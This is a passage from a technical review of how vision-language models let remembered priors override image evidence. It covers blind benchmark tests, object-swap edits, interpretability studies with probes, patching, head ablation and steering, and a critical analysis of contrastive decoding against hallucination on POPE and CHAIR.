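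Models can often guess the answers to diagram and academic questions without the image, too. *MMGist* (2026) measured text-only accuracy of 67 percent on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51 percent on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. It attributes such scores to wording that makes only one answer plausible and to questions that need only general knowledge.

### A guessable question and an ignored image

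A model with a high blind score can guess the answers without the image, but it may still use the image when it has one. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk. The picture shows the answer, but "gray" is also the obvious guess, so a model answers "gray" whether or not it looks at the picture.

The ideal observer would also do well on such questions without the image. For an ordinary yellow banana, suppose the prior log-odds for "yellow" are +6.9 and a clear photograph adds +9. The total is +15.9 with the photograph and +6.9 without it, so the answer is "yellow" both times. The photograph contributes more than half of the total log-odds, but removing it doesn't lower accuracy because the prior already favors the right answer.

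The same problem affects whole benchmarks. Two hypothetical models could each score 50 percent blind and 80 percent sighted on a test of 1,000 four-option questions. Both would have a retention of (50 − 25) / (80 − 25), or 45 percent, the same as GPT-5.1's on MMMU-Pro. But the first model could use the picture on every question, while the second keeps its blind answer on the 500 questions it got right blind and uses the picture only on the other 500, getting 300 of those right.

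An experimenter can tell the two models apart by editing the pictures for the 500 guessable questions so that the right answer to each one changes. If the edited pictures are as easy to read as the originals, the first model still gets about 400 right. The second model gets none, because it repeats its old answers.

The pairs in VQA v2 follow the same logic, and the counterfactual images described earlier apply it to things that models know well. In Vankadaru and DuTell's main test, models usually followed the image, so they often use an image even when they have a firm guess without it. Asadi and colleagues state that their results don't show that models never use images. Guessable questions are still a problem for developers, partly because training on them does little to teach a model to use the image.

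A low blind score shows that a benchmark's text doesn't give the answers away, but it doesn't show that the model would follow an image that contradicts a strong expectation. A model has no firm prior about whether a particular rower passed in front of a particular boat, so questions like this rarely create the conflict that leads to prior override.

### Swapping the object in question

Lan and colleagues took photographs for which the right answer had been "yes" and used an image generator to replace the object in the question with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. Six models still answered "yes" 27 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 93 to 99 percent on the original photographs. Most models changed many of their answers, so they were using the image, but they should have changed nearly all of them.

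The log-odds for "yes" were higher with the edited picture than with no picture, so something in the edited picture still supported "yes". The remaining errors therefore don't show that the models fell back on the text. If a glove is removed from a picture of a baseball game, for example, the players and the field still suggest that one is present. The expectation then comes from the rest of the scene, which the model weighs too heavily against the glove's absence. Traces left by the editing could also have contributed.

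Swaps also need a control, because any edit might disturb a model enough to change its answer. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) uses questions that require counting the objects in one part of a picture. Some swaps change the correct count, while others recolour an object elsewhere and leave the count the same. A model that follows the relevant evidence should change its answer only when the correct count changes. The paper makes these swaps in the network's stored record of the image. It also checks that replacing a record with an identical one leaves the output unchanged.

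*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and edited images and sorts the answers to the edited ones into correct, prior-following and other. A model that gives the usual answer despite the edit may have overridden the image, while one that gives a different wrong answer has more likely misread it.

### Is a missing image too unusual an input?

Developers train vision-language models mostly on questions about pictures the model is given. One objection to blind tests is that a question about a missing picture is so unlike this training that we can learn little from the answer about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

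Some evidence supports the objection. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) gave the same text-only questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from the same family. The vision-language model was overconfident, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well than the language model's did. A prior measured without the image may therefore look stronger than it is when the image is present. But the two models were also trained differently, so the missing image may not explain the whole difference.

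Lan and colleagues found that models can treat an absent image differently from an unreadable one. When "unknown" was added as a possible answer, Gemma-3-12B chose it 78 percent of the time under heavy noise and Qwen3-VL-32B 81 percent, but neither model chose it when there was no image. Most of the other models rarely chose it in either case. Pure noise provides no more evidence than no image, so an ideal observer would give the same answer in both cases. For these two models, answers given without an image aren't a reliable guide to how they answer when the image provides poor evidence.

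Some models return nothing when the image is removed. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, GPT-5.5, under a tight limit on output length, gave an empty response to 79 percent of questions without the image and 38 percent with it. That left only 805 of the 4,751 questions for comparing its scores in the two conditions, and those were not a random sample.

Replacing the image with a blank picture means the model still receives an image, but the blank picture introduces new content. If the question asks for the colour of a wall, "grey" is a reasonable description of a plain grey rectangle. An unrelated photograph is more like ordinary input, but it can also suggest a wrong answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tests models with unrelated, blank and noisy pictures, and checks whether their responses flag a problem. Using several replacements makes it easier to see which results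 depend on the choice of replacement.

If a model scores well above chance without the image, the text was enough to answer many of the questions, however strange the input was, so a high blind score is good evidence against a benchmark. A low score is weaker evidence in its favour, because the questions may need the image or the model may have refused or become confused. The strangeness of the input matters most when researchers treat the blind answer as a measure of the prior, as they do when they use it to correct the answer the model gives with the image.

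Images also go missing in ordinary use, when an upload fails or a program drops an attachment before the model receives it. The blind test is realistic for these cases, and the correct response is to ask for the image.

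## Where inside the network the remembered answer wins

Researchers can withhold the image to see which answer a model's prior favours, then restore it to see which answer the model gives. To find where in the network the prior's answer prevails, they need to read and overwrite the model's internal values, so they work with open models, mostly fairly small ones.

### Three tools for looking inside

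A language model has a stack of layers, often about 30. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. Components called attention heads copy information between tokens, so the word "banana" can pick up a colour from the image. The model computes its next word from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, so the banana's colour can affect the answer only if it reaches that token's position, called the answer position.

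A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the pictured colour from the hidden states at one layer. If the probe also works on new pictures, that layer contains the colour in an easily readable form.

The logit lens, which needs no training, takes a hidden state from an intermediate layer and applies the network's own last step, which normally turns the final state into logits. This gives the score each word would get if the network stopped there, so a researcher can see at which layer "purple" overtakes "yellow". Vankadaru and DuTell used a version of this on three models of the LLaVA family. In 80 to 83 percent of cases, the difference between the two scores at layer 20 of 32 was already enough to distinguish conflicts where the final answer would follow the image from those where it would not. In Qwen2.5-VL, the figure three quarters of the way through the network was only 57 percent,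 close to guessing. A low figure may mean that the answer is not yet determined at that depth, or that the network represents it differently there.

Activation patching tests how much the hidden states at a given layer affect the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on an image of a yellow banana and saves its hidden states, then runs it on an image of a purple one, replacing the states at one layer with the saved ones before the later layers run. Suppose the logit for "purple" minus the logit for "yellow" is +2 for the purple banana, −6 for the yellow one and −2 after the patch. The two original runs differ by 8 logits and the patch shifts the result by 4, so the replaced states account for half of the difference. A related test, ablation, replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs.

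### The colour survives when the answer is wrong

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used all three tools on their recoloured objects. The probes recovered the pictured colour about equally well whether or not the model reported it. The researchers also measured how far a model's hidden states moved when a recoloured object replaced an ordinary one. In ten models, the average distance for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones, and the distance barely predicted whether a particular answer would be right.

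Across seven of the models, the gap between the two answers' logits at the final layer had a correlation of 0.85 with how often a model followed the picture. But the final logits determine the answer, so this is nearly true by definition and doesn't explain why the gap is small in some models.

In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered details survive to the network's final layer. They trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from the image tokens' hidden states at that layer. The training photographs were all ordinary, so the generator had no chance to learn to add legs to animals. The researchers then applied it to three models that almost always miscounted the legs of altered animals. People found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98 percent of the reconstructed animals.

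However, information about an extra leg can remain in the image tokens without ever reaching the last token, from which the model takes its answer. After the final layer, there are no more attention heads to copy it there.

In a patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied states from a run on the ordinary picture into a run on the recoloured one. Overwriting every position changed 60 to 84 percent of the outputs. Most of this effect came from the image tokens, and overwriting only the text tokens changed at most 2 percent of outputs. Overwriting only the last token left 90 to 98 percent unchanged, probably because later layers could still copy the pictured colour from the untouched image tokens.

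None of the patches changed an answer from the usual colour to the pictured one, but the inserted states came from a picture showing the usual colour, so such a change was very unlikely. The researchers nevertheless take the result as evidence that the influence runs in one direction.

### The route from the image to the answer position

Vankadaru and DuTell traced how the evidence moves through the network. Converting a picture to greyscale removes part of the evidence and lowers the margin. They copied states from the greyscale run into the colour run, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the drop in margin each copy reproduced. The table gives the results as percentages for LLaVA-1.5 on 144 conflicts.

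| Layers overwritten | Image positions | Other words in the prompt | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12–15 | 93 | 11 | 11 |
| 16–19 | 79 | 13 | 32 |
| 20–23 | 45 | 9 | 71 |
| 24–27 | 19 | 4 | 88 |
| 28–31 | 7 | 3 | 98 |

The rows can add up to more than 100 because the same evidence can be present in two places while the network is copying it. The two columns cross in any model, since the evidence starts at the image positions and ends at the answer position, so the informative measurement is the depth at which they cross. Across eleven models, this ranged from 53 percent of the way through the network in Llama-3.2 to 74 percent in Fuyu.

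The models differ more in the path the evidence takes. In Fuyu, the other words in the prompt never accounted for more than about 6 percent of the effect, so nearly all of the evidence went straight from the image to the answer position. In LFM2-VL, the other words accounted for up to 40 percent.

Vankadaru and DuTell then repeated the analysis with pictures that matched the model's priors. In all nine models they compared, the crossing fell in the same group of layers as before or in an adjacent one. A model therefore appears to process a purple banana by the same route as a yellow one, with no separate mechanism for conflicts. Altering this route to prevent overrides will also change how the model processes ordinary pictures.

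### Heads that supply the remembered answer

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, looked for the attention heads that supply the prior's answer in five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. They showed each model a recoloured object, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry was "here" or what colour strawberries "usually" are. Using the same picture for both questions, they copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other.

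Only 2.5 to 4.8 percent of the heads had a marked effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. The researchers then zeroed the output of the 8 to 24 heads per model that promoted the requested answer. This changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers to the "usually" question, typically from red to blue, but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the answers to the "here" question.

A few of these heads, in late layers, seem to write the answer directly. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the difference in such a head's output between the two questions, the pictured colour was among the 20 strongest words in over 80 percent of cases. Most of the other heads seem to affect which information reaches the answer position. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads gave the image about 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention for the "here" question than for the "usually"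 question. In PaliGemma the attention hardly changed, so the heads must have picked up different information from the same places.

Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the picture by default and need these heads to override it with memory. The experiment supports this when the model is asked to recall a typical color, since "red" is the correct answer to the "usually" question. It is weaker evidence about prior override, where a model answers "red" when asked about the strawberry in the picture. The analysis kept only cases where the model answered both questions correctly, which excluded every such error. The heads may also cause unrequested recall, but showing that would require testing them on those errors.

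The contrast between memory-based and picture-based answers also depends on how the researchers choose the heads. When they chose heads by varying the picture and keeping the question the same, ablating those heads changed 1.8 to 40.6 percent of picture-based answers. In some models, then, following the picture also relies on a small set of heads. The original pattern reappeared on odd scenes from WHOOPS, where ablation changed 38 to 59 percent of memory-based answers and 4 to 14 percent of picture-based ones, although each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples.

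### Why evidence is easier to remove than to restore

Using half of the WHOOPS conflicts, Vankadaru and DuTell picked the 20 attention heads in each model that added most to the score of the answer supported by the image. On the other half, they replaced each head's output with its average. In seven of the eight architectures, this switched the model to the prior's answer in 4 to 25 percent of the cases where it had favored the image's, compared with at most 6.5 percent for random heads from the same layers. When they instead tripled each head's deviation from its average, nine models switched to the image's answer in 12 to 33 percent of the cases where they had favored the prior's.

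The percentages for ablation and amplification have different bases, so amplification's higher percentage doesn't mean it was more effective. In LLaVA-1.5, ablation reversed 15 of the 143 image wins in the test half, and amplification recovered 8 of the 57 prior wins.

Amplification also transfers poorly. On ViLP, amplifying the same heads recovered more prior wins than amplifying random heads in only five of the nine models, and tripling them lost 3 to 12 percent of the image wins.

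One measurement in LLaVA-1.5 helps explain the difference. In cases the prior had won, ablating the heads lowered the margin by about 0.3 logits, so they had been favouring the image by that amount. Tripling their output added only 0.1, whereas a proportional response would have added 0.6. The later layers evidently absorbed most of the extra signal, perhaps because these networks rescale their hidden states before each step. Ablation can reverse a narrow image win by removing a small contribution, but amplification has to overcome the prior's whole lead by boosting a weak signal.

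The researchers also tried amplifying the heads only when the logit lens favoured the prior partway through the network. Doubling or tripling the heads' strength raised the image's win rate by 0 to 7 percentage points on WHOOPS and changed it by −2 to +6 points on ViLP. Only Fuyu improved reliably on both.

Gemma-3-12B seemed to be an exception because of how its heads were selected. Ablating the 20 selected heads reversed only 1.8 percent of image wins. The selection method counts what a head adds directly to the answer's score but ignores what later layers do with the head's output, and in this model it chose ten heads from the first layer. When Vankadaru and DuTell instead ranked heads by the estimated effect of removing them, they found a set in the second half of the network whose ablation reversed 7.4 percent of image wins, compared with at most 2.5 percent for random sets.

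Gemma-3-12B was still hard to correct. Amplifying the better set on ViLP recovered only 2.5 percent of prior wins and pushed the average margin in those cases 12 logits further towards the prior. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, ablating late heads lowered the margin by 1.6 logits but reversed only 1.9 percent of image wins, so a component can affect the margin but rarely change the answer.

### Steering between the image and the prior

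Steering changes the hidden state along one direction instead of scaling individual heads. Li and colleagues tested it on 3,049 pictures, including one of the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They asked each question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. A model scored a point only if it preferred the right answer both times, so a model that gave the same answer regardless of the instruction scored nothing.

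Six models averaged 14.7 percent across five kinds of conflict. After the researchers fine-tuned them on one kind, which covered places and times, the average across all five rose to 52.7 percent. The gains extended to colour and size, but the models barely improved at judging which of two objects was heavier, which requires an inference from the picture.

Using activation patching on the fine-tuned models, Li and colleagues found the layers where the instruction took effect and learned a single direction u, a list of numbers of length one, that separated the two instructions. If h is the hidden state at the answer position, the steered state is

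h_new = h − (h·u)u + c·u

The first subtraction removes the state's existing component along u, and the last term sets that component to a chosen value c. Depending on c, the model favours either the image or the prior. Applying this edit to the original models, with no instruction in the prompt, raised the score from 14.7 to 37.7 percent. A random direction gave 5.9 percent, so the improvement depended on the direction rather than on disturbing the network in general.

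Steering makes a model's reliance on the image adjustable, but a person still has to choose c. An ideal observer would also have to work out how much to rely on each image, and corrections that always push the same way tend to fall short of this. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three LLaVA models on yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs, shifting the models along a direction based on their answers without the image. Accuracy rose by 3 to 14 percentage points when the photograph contradicted the answer given without the image, and fell by 3 to 12 points when the two agreed. Overall accuracy fell slightly.

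Steering may also work best well before the layer where the outcome becomes visible. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues steered early layers in three models and raised the share of colours the models reported correctly by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. In InternVL2, steering at the layer where the picture's answer overtook the prior's added at most 0.3 points.

In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test of whether a model can be made to follow a picture that conflicts with its caption. After the model gives the answer shown in the picture, they edit the picture and check that the answer changes to match. When told to use the image, Gemma-3-4B answered 34 percent of one benchmark's questions correctly before the edit, but only 15 percent correctly both before and after it. More than half of its correct answers therefore did not reliably follow the picture.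 A word specially trained to mean "look" gave better control than ordinary instructions did.

### Does the model see but not say?

*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a probe can wrongly suggest that a model extracted the right answer from an image but did not output it. Researchers often summarise results like those above in this way. Liao, Shen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, then replaced each picture with a plain grey one. The table gives percentage accuracy on a choice between two opposite directions, where guessing gives 50.

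| Direction | Probe | Model with the picture | Model with a grey picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 85 | 82 | 49 |
| Above or below | 94 | 59 | 60 |
| In front or behind | 77 | 31 | 45 |

In the middle row, the model mostly answered "above" by default, and amplifying the signal corresponding to the right answer adjusted that habit without drawing on the picture. The amplification raised accuracy from 59 to 79 percent with the real picture, and by almost as much, 19 points, with a grey one. Without the grey-picture result, the row would look like a clear case of unspoken knowledge, because the probe almost always found the right answer.

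Liao and colleagues think the probe was also reading this default. But always giving the more common answer would be right only 69 percent of the time, so a fixed default can't explain the probe's 94 percent accuracy. The probe may have used the names of the objects, since lamps are usually above tables, or it may have found visual information that the model never used. Training the same probe on hidden states from grey pictures would help distinguish these explanations.

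The model in the last row did use the picture, but it tended to draw the wrong answer from it. It scored below chance with the picture and near chance without it, so the visual information was causing the errors. Amplifying that information would make such a model worse.

Probes can also miss information that a model is using. The 2026 paper *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* applied two probes to the same states at the answer position. It reports that on computer-generated scenes, a probe for the closer object did little better than chance, while a probe for the letter of the correct option reached 91 percent in one model. By that stage the model had apparently converted the closer object (such as "the mug") into its option letter (such as "A"), so a researcher who tested only for the object would have concluded that the information was missing.

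The evidence that models have visual information they don't use is stronger for conflicts with memory. When Vankadaru and DuTell ran the grey-picture control on their LLaVA models, nearly all of the image wins disappeared, so those answers did depend on the picture. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied overrides on the altered pictures from VLMBias. They trained probes to read the count of legs or other parts from the hidden state at the answer position. When the model gave the usual count, an accurate probe at some intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50 percent in about half of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62 percent for the 7B version. In these cases, the evidence had reached the position from which the model answers. The remaining cases lack this support for the claim that the model "sees but does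 not say".

Zhou and colleagues then used patching to measure how much the evidence affected the smaller model's answer. For 197 pairs of pictures, they ran the model on the ordinary picture and replaced the state at the answer position with the state from the altered picture. This had almost no effect in the middle layers. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the true count rose from 0.07 to 0.22 logits, mainly because of that layer's attention heads, and it reached 0.30 by the last layer.

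Overwriting the last layer's state produces the same output as the altered picture, so 0.30 logits is the average effect of the alteration on the model's preference between the two counts. This multiplies the odds of the true count by about 1.35, which even a weak prior for the usual count can outweigh.

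## Contrastive decoding: comparing answers with and without the image

Contrastive decoding runs a model twice, once on the full input and once with less visual information, and compares the scores it gives each possible next word. It favours the words whose scores depend most on the picture. The method needs only these scores, whereas amplifying attention heads or steering hidden states requires access to the model's internal values. Researchers have used it mainly against object hallucination, in which a model names things that are not in the picture.

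### The calculation

The original form, as *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) describes it, compared a strong language model with a weak one and lowered the scores of words that the weak model favoured. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, compared one model's scores with and without a document in the prompt. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, did the same with a clean picture and a noisy copy. At each step, every token in the vocabulary receives the score

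(1 + α) × full-input score − α × degraded-input score

The scores are logits, and α sets the strength of the contrast. With α = 0, the model decodes as usual. Leng and colleagues used α = 1.

In the invented example of the purple banana, the model gave "yellow" a logit of 12 and "purple" a logit of 11 with the image, and 12 and 6 without it. With α = 1, "yellow" scores 2 × 12 − 12 = 12 and "purple" scores 2 × 11 − 6 = 16, so the model now answers "purple".

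The subtraction can also raise the score of an irrelevant word. Suppose an unrelated word has a logit of 3 with the image and −12 without it. Its contrastive score is 18, the highest of the three. A plausibility filter prevents this by discarding every word whose probability in the full pass is less than β times that of the most probable word. Leng and colleagues set β to 0.1. The filter removes the unrelated word, which is about 8,000 times less probable than "yellow", but keeps "purple", which is 37 percent as probable as "yellow". The model then chooses among the remaining words, adds its choice to both inputs and repeats the process for the next word.

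At a cutoff of 0.1, the filter also means that contrastive decoding can reverse only fairly close decisions. If the full pass gives the prior's answer a logit more than 2.3 above that of the answer the image supports, the filter discards the image-supported answer before the contrast is applied (ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3).

### How the variants degrade the input

Leng and colleagues add random noise to the picture in many small steps. In their example, which shows a black banana among other fruit, "black" becomes less probable as the noise increases, while "yellow" and "green" become more probable. The noise moves the model's answer towards the prior, as the method requires. The method in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* removes the picture, so the comparison is with the answer the model gives from the text alone.

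Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) keep the image and change the instruction in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*. They add a misleading role, such as "You are a confused object detector", which makes models more likely to name absent objects that are common in similar scenes, like a fork near a dining table.

Huo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Introspective Decoding*, leave the picture and the instruction unchanged but, after the first few layers, keep only the image tokens that receive the least attention. They argue that these neglected parts of the picture produce errors related to the scene, while noise over the whole picture produces arbitrary errors. The method repeats the selection for every word. It also takes less compute than a full second pass, because the later layers process far fewer tokens.

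In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe AvisC, which does the opposite. It keeps the image tokens that attract unusually high attention, which it treats as uninformative, and sets the others to zero. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) also covers a method that trains a version of the model to attend more to the image, instead of weakening the image, and uses the ordinary model as the weaker side of the contrast.

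### What the subtraction does to evidence and prior

Suppose that, for two candidate answers, the full pass gives log-odds of evidence + prior, and the degraded pass gives the prior alone. The contrastive log-odds are then

(1 + α) × (evidence + prior) − α × prior = (1 + α) × evidence + prior

Shi and colleagues' method leaves the prior at full strength and multiplies the evidence by 1 + α, although they describe it as factoring out the prior. Wang and colleagues' formula for the instruction method subtracts λ times the disturbed score from the ordinary score without first increasing the ordinary score, so a prior that both passes share cancels at λ = 1. The later tests of the instruction method mostly use the 1 + α form.

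A degraded pass usually keeps some of the evidence. If it keeps a share κ, its log-odds are κ × evidence + prior, and the result is

(1 + α(1 − κ)) × evidence + prior

Removing the image sets κ to zero, which gives the full factor of 1 + α. If the second pass keeps all the evidence, κ is one and the contrast has no effect.

With α = 1, κ = 0, a prior of −3 and evidence of +2, the full pass gives −1, so the model follows its prior. The contrast gives 2 × 2 − 3 = +1, so the model follows the image. If the image is right, the method has corrected an error. With κ = 0.5, the factor multiplying the evidence falls from 2 to 1.5 and the result is zero, a tie.

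Now suppose the figures are the same, but the prior is right and the image is misleading, perhaps because coloured light falls on an ordinary banana. The full pass gives −1, which is correct, and the contrast changes it to +1, which is wrong. Because the figures are the same in both cases, the method makes the same change whether it corrects an error or introduces one.

If the model's log-odds are accurate, the harmful changes outnumber the useful ones. At log-odds of −1, the answer the image favors is right 27 percent of the time, so reversing 100 such answers would correct 27 errors and create 73. Amplification is justified when the model gives the image too little weight. A model with an integration weight of 0.5 counts half of the evidence, and α = 1 with κ = 0 restores the missing half. Doubling the evidence also leads to the same choice as halving the prior, so amplification suits a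 model whose prior is twice as strong as it should be. It can't help a model that has misread the image, because it doubles the mistaken evidence.

The right α therefore depends on the model and the task. The image weights that Barua and colleagues measured are too uncertain to justify using the same α for all models.

Tests can miss the risk if the new information is always correct. Shi and colleagues used documents edited to contradict what models remember and counted the document's answer as correct. With α = 1, the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-30B rose from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested the reverse case by adding a false passage to prompts about facts that each language model already knew. Existing contrastive methods then gave the right answer less than 6 percent of the time.

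Jiang and colleagues propose changing the multiplier at each word. Their method increases the passage's influence when the model is more confident with the passage than without it, and reduces that influence otherwise. This raised accuracy with false passages to between 16 and 33 percent, without lowering accuracy when the passage was true. Accuracy with false passages probably stayed low because a clearly worded falsehood can also make a model confident.

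### The shift towards "yes"

The main test of these methods with images is POPE, the set of questions about whether a photograph contains a particular object. The right answer is "yes" for half of them. Its designers choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The last set, which they call adversarial, is usually the hardest because the scene makes the wrong answer plausible.

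Leng and colleagues reported that the visual method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3 to 87.7 percent on photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, when the absent objects it was asked about were chosen at random. The model found 83 percent of the objects that were present, up from 73 percent, but a slightly smaller share of its "yes" answers were correct.

A model could produce this pattern just by saying "yes" more often. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) tested this with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. On the same kind of COCO questions, the visual method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39 to 46 percent and accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On adversarial questions from another collection, GQA, the model already said "yes" 54 percent of the time. The method raised that to 63 percent, and accuracy fell from 80.9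 to 78.0 percent.

The noisy pass causes this. An ideal observer would fall back on its prior when the image is unreadable, but LLaVA-1.5 tends to answer "no". With the noisy image alone, it answered "yes" to only 28 percent of the COCO questions. If noise lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 2 on every question, subtracting the noisy pass at α = 1 raises them by 2, whether or not the object is there.

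Yin and colleagues show the same effect in a counting task. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As noise in the image increased, its count fell to three, then two, then none, but with contrastive decoding it still answered four. The noise hid fruit from the model without revealing a prior expectation that contrastive decoding could correct.

They then tried two sham methods that use no contrast. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question raised accuracy from 87.1 to 87.6 percent on the COCO questions whose absent objects were chosen at random. Changing close decisions to "yes" raised it to 89.6 percent, a larger gain than the visual method produced. A higher POPE score is therefore poor evidence that the contrast helps, although these results don't rule out a useful effect.

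### The filter and greedy decoding

Leng and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling, not with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word. The plausibility filter makes sampling more like greedy decoding because it removes the less probable options. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent, so sampling produces the wrong answer about once in eleven times. The filter's cutoff is a tenth of the top probability, here 9.12 percent, so it removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly, even without any contrast.

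Yin and colleagues conclude that the filter accounts for nearly all of the gains over sampling. But in their nine GQA comparisons, across three models and three kinds of absent object, the filter alone accounts for about 70 percent of the visual method's average gain. The visual method beat the filter in all nine, by 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. The contrast may have produced some of this margin by making sampling pick the leading answer more often. If the right answer leads by 1 logit, sampling between two answers picks it 73 percent of the time. If the contrast widens the lead to 2 logits, sampling picks it 88 percent of the time. Greedy decoding would pick it in both cases. In the three GQA comparisons for LLaVA-1.5-7B, plain greedy decoding was 2.8 to 5.3 points more accurate than the visual method with sampling.

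The same problem affects captions. CHAIR compares the objects named in a caption with the objects labelled in the photograph. One version of the score is the percentage of captions that name at least one absent object. Another is the percentage of object mentions that are wrong. CHAIR covers only the 80 kinds of object in COCO, so it misses errors about anything else.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured CHAIR on 500 photographs. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object absent from the photograph, so lower is better. Both contrastive methods include the filter.

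| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual method | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Self-introspective method | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Filter alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. The self-introspective method, which adds a contrast to the filter, produced more accurate captions than the filter alone on LLaVA-1.5 but less accurate ones on the two newer models.

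Huo and colleagues report that their self-introspective method raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's adversarial COCO questions from 79.3 percent with greedy decoding to 83.3 percent. But Yin and colleagues measured 83.6 percent for the same model with greedy decoding and 82.3 percent with the self-introspective method. The average of Yin and colleagues' three greedy scores on COCO also matches the overall 85.5 percent that Bendre and colleagues obtained. The gain that Huo and colleagues report therefore seems to depend on a low baseline.

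### Does the correction depend on whether the model is wrong?

A correction for hallucination should lower the log-odds of "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. Bendre and colleagues tested this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. They ranked the questions that the model answered "yes" (about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly) by how strongly each method pushed the answer towards "no".

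They summarised each ranking with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong "yes" ranks above a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking carries no information about errors. The visual method scored 0.523 (95 percent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55), the instruction method 0.639 and the self-introspective method 0.691. As a check, the researchers built an artificial correction from a probe for the object's presence. It scored about 0.89, so the test can detect a selective correction.

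On average, the visual method raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.3 when "yes" was wrong and by 3.6 when it was right. It made 96.5 percent of the wrong answers more likely. The self-introspective method raised the log-odds by 1.6 for wrong answers and 3.1 for right ones. It therefore distinguishes the two groups to some extent, but it favors "yes" enough overall that it still strengthens most of the errors.

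Bendre and colleagues call the relationship too weak to be useful because whether an answer was a hallucination explains less than 3 percent of the variation in the self-introspective method's corrections. That figure is low partly because only about 7 percent of the "yes" answers were wrong. If right and wrong "yes" answers were equally common and the corrections were normally distributed within each group, the same AUC would correspond to roughly 11 percent.

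Another control gives stronger evidence against the methods as people use them. The researchers replaced the correction with a constant, adding 0.84 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. This raised accuracy from 85.5 percent with greedy decoding to 86.9 percent, while the best contrastive method, the self-introspective one, reached 85.9 percent. They chose the constant using the same questions, which favours it slightly, but fitting a single number to 9,000 answers leaves little room for overfitting.

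For captions, they replaced the visual method's corrections with random noise of the same average size and spread, and kept the filter. With this noise, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named an absent object fell from 57.2 to 51.4 percent. For the self-introspective method, the share barely changed, from 51.8 to 51.5 percent. The noise matched to the visual method had a standard deviation of only 0.38 logits, so this control is close to using the filter alone. The result shows that the visual method's corrections were no better than random ones in captions, and probably worse.

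### Scoring the correction directly

Chen and colleagues designed CONCOR to measure the correction separately from the filter, the bias towards "yes" and the effects of earlier words in a caption. For each of 2,000 COCO photographs, they asked two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, to choose from five objects, only one of which was in the picture. Of the four absent objects, one often appears with something in the picture, one suits the scene as a whole, one is out of place and one is random. They asked each question five times with the options in different positions, and counted an answer as correct if the model was right at least three times.

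For each object, the researchers subtracted the degraded-pass logit from the full-pass logit. Their score is this difference for the true object minus the average difference for the absent objects. It equals the change in log-odds that the contrast produces at α = 1 in the derivation, averaged over the wrong answers. A positive score means the contrast favours the true object. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 71.1 percent of the questions correctly without contrast.

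| Method | Mean score | Positive scores (%) | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 (%) | Accuracy, α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | −0.03 | 41.6 | 62 | 100 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
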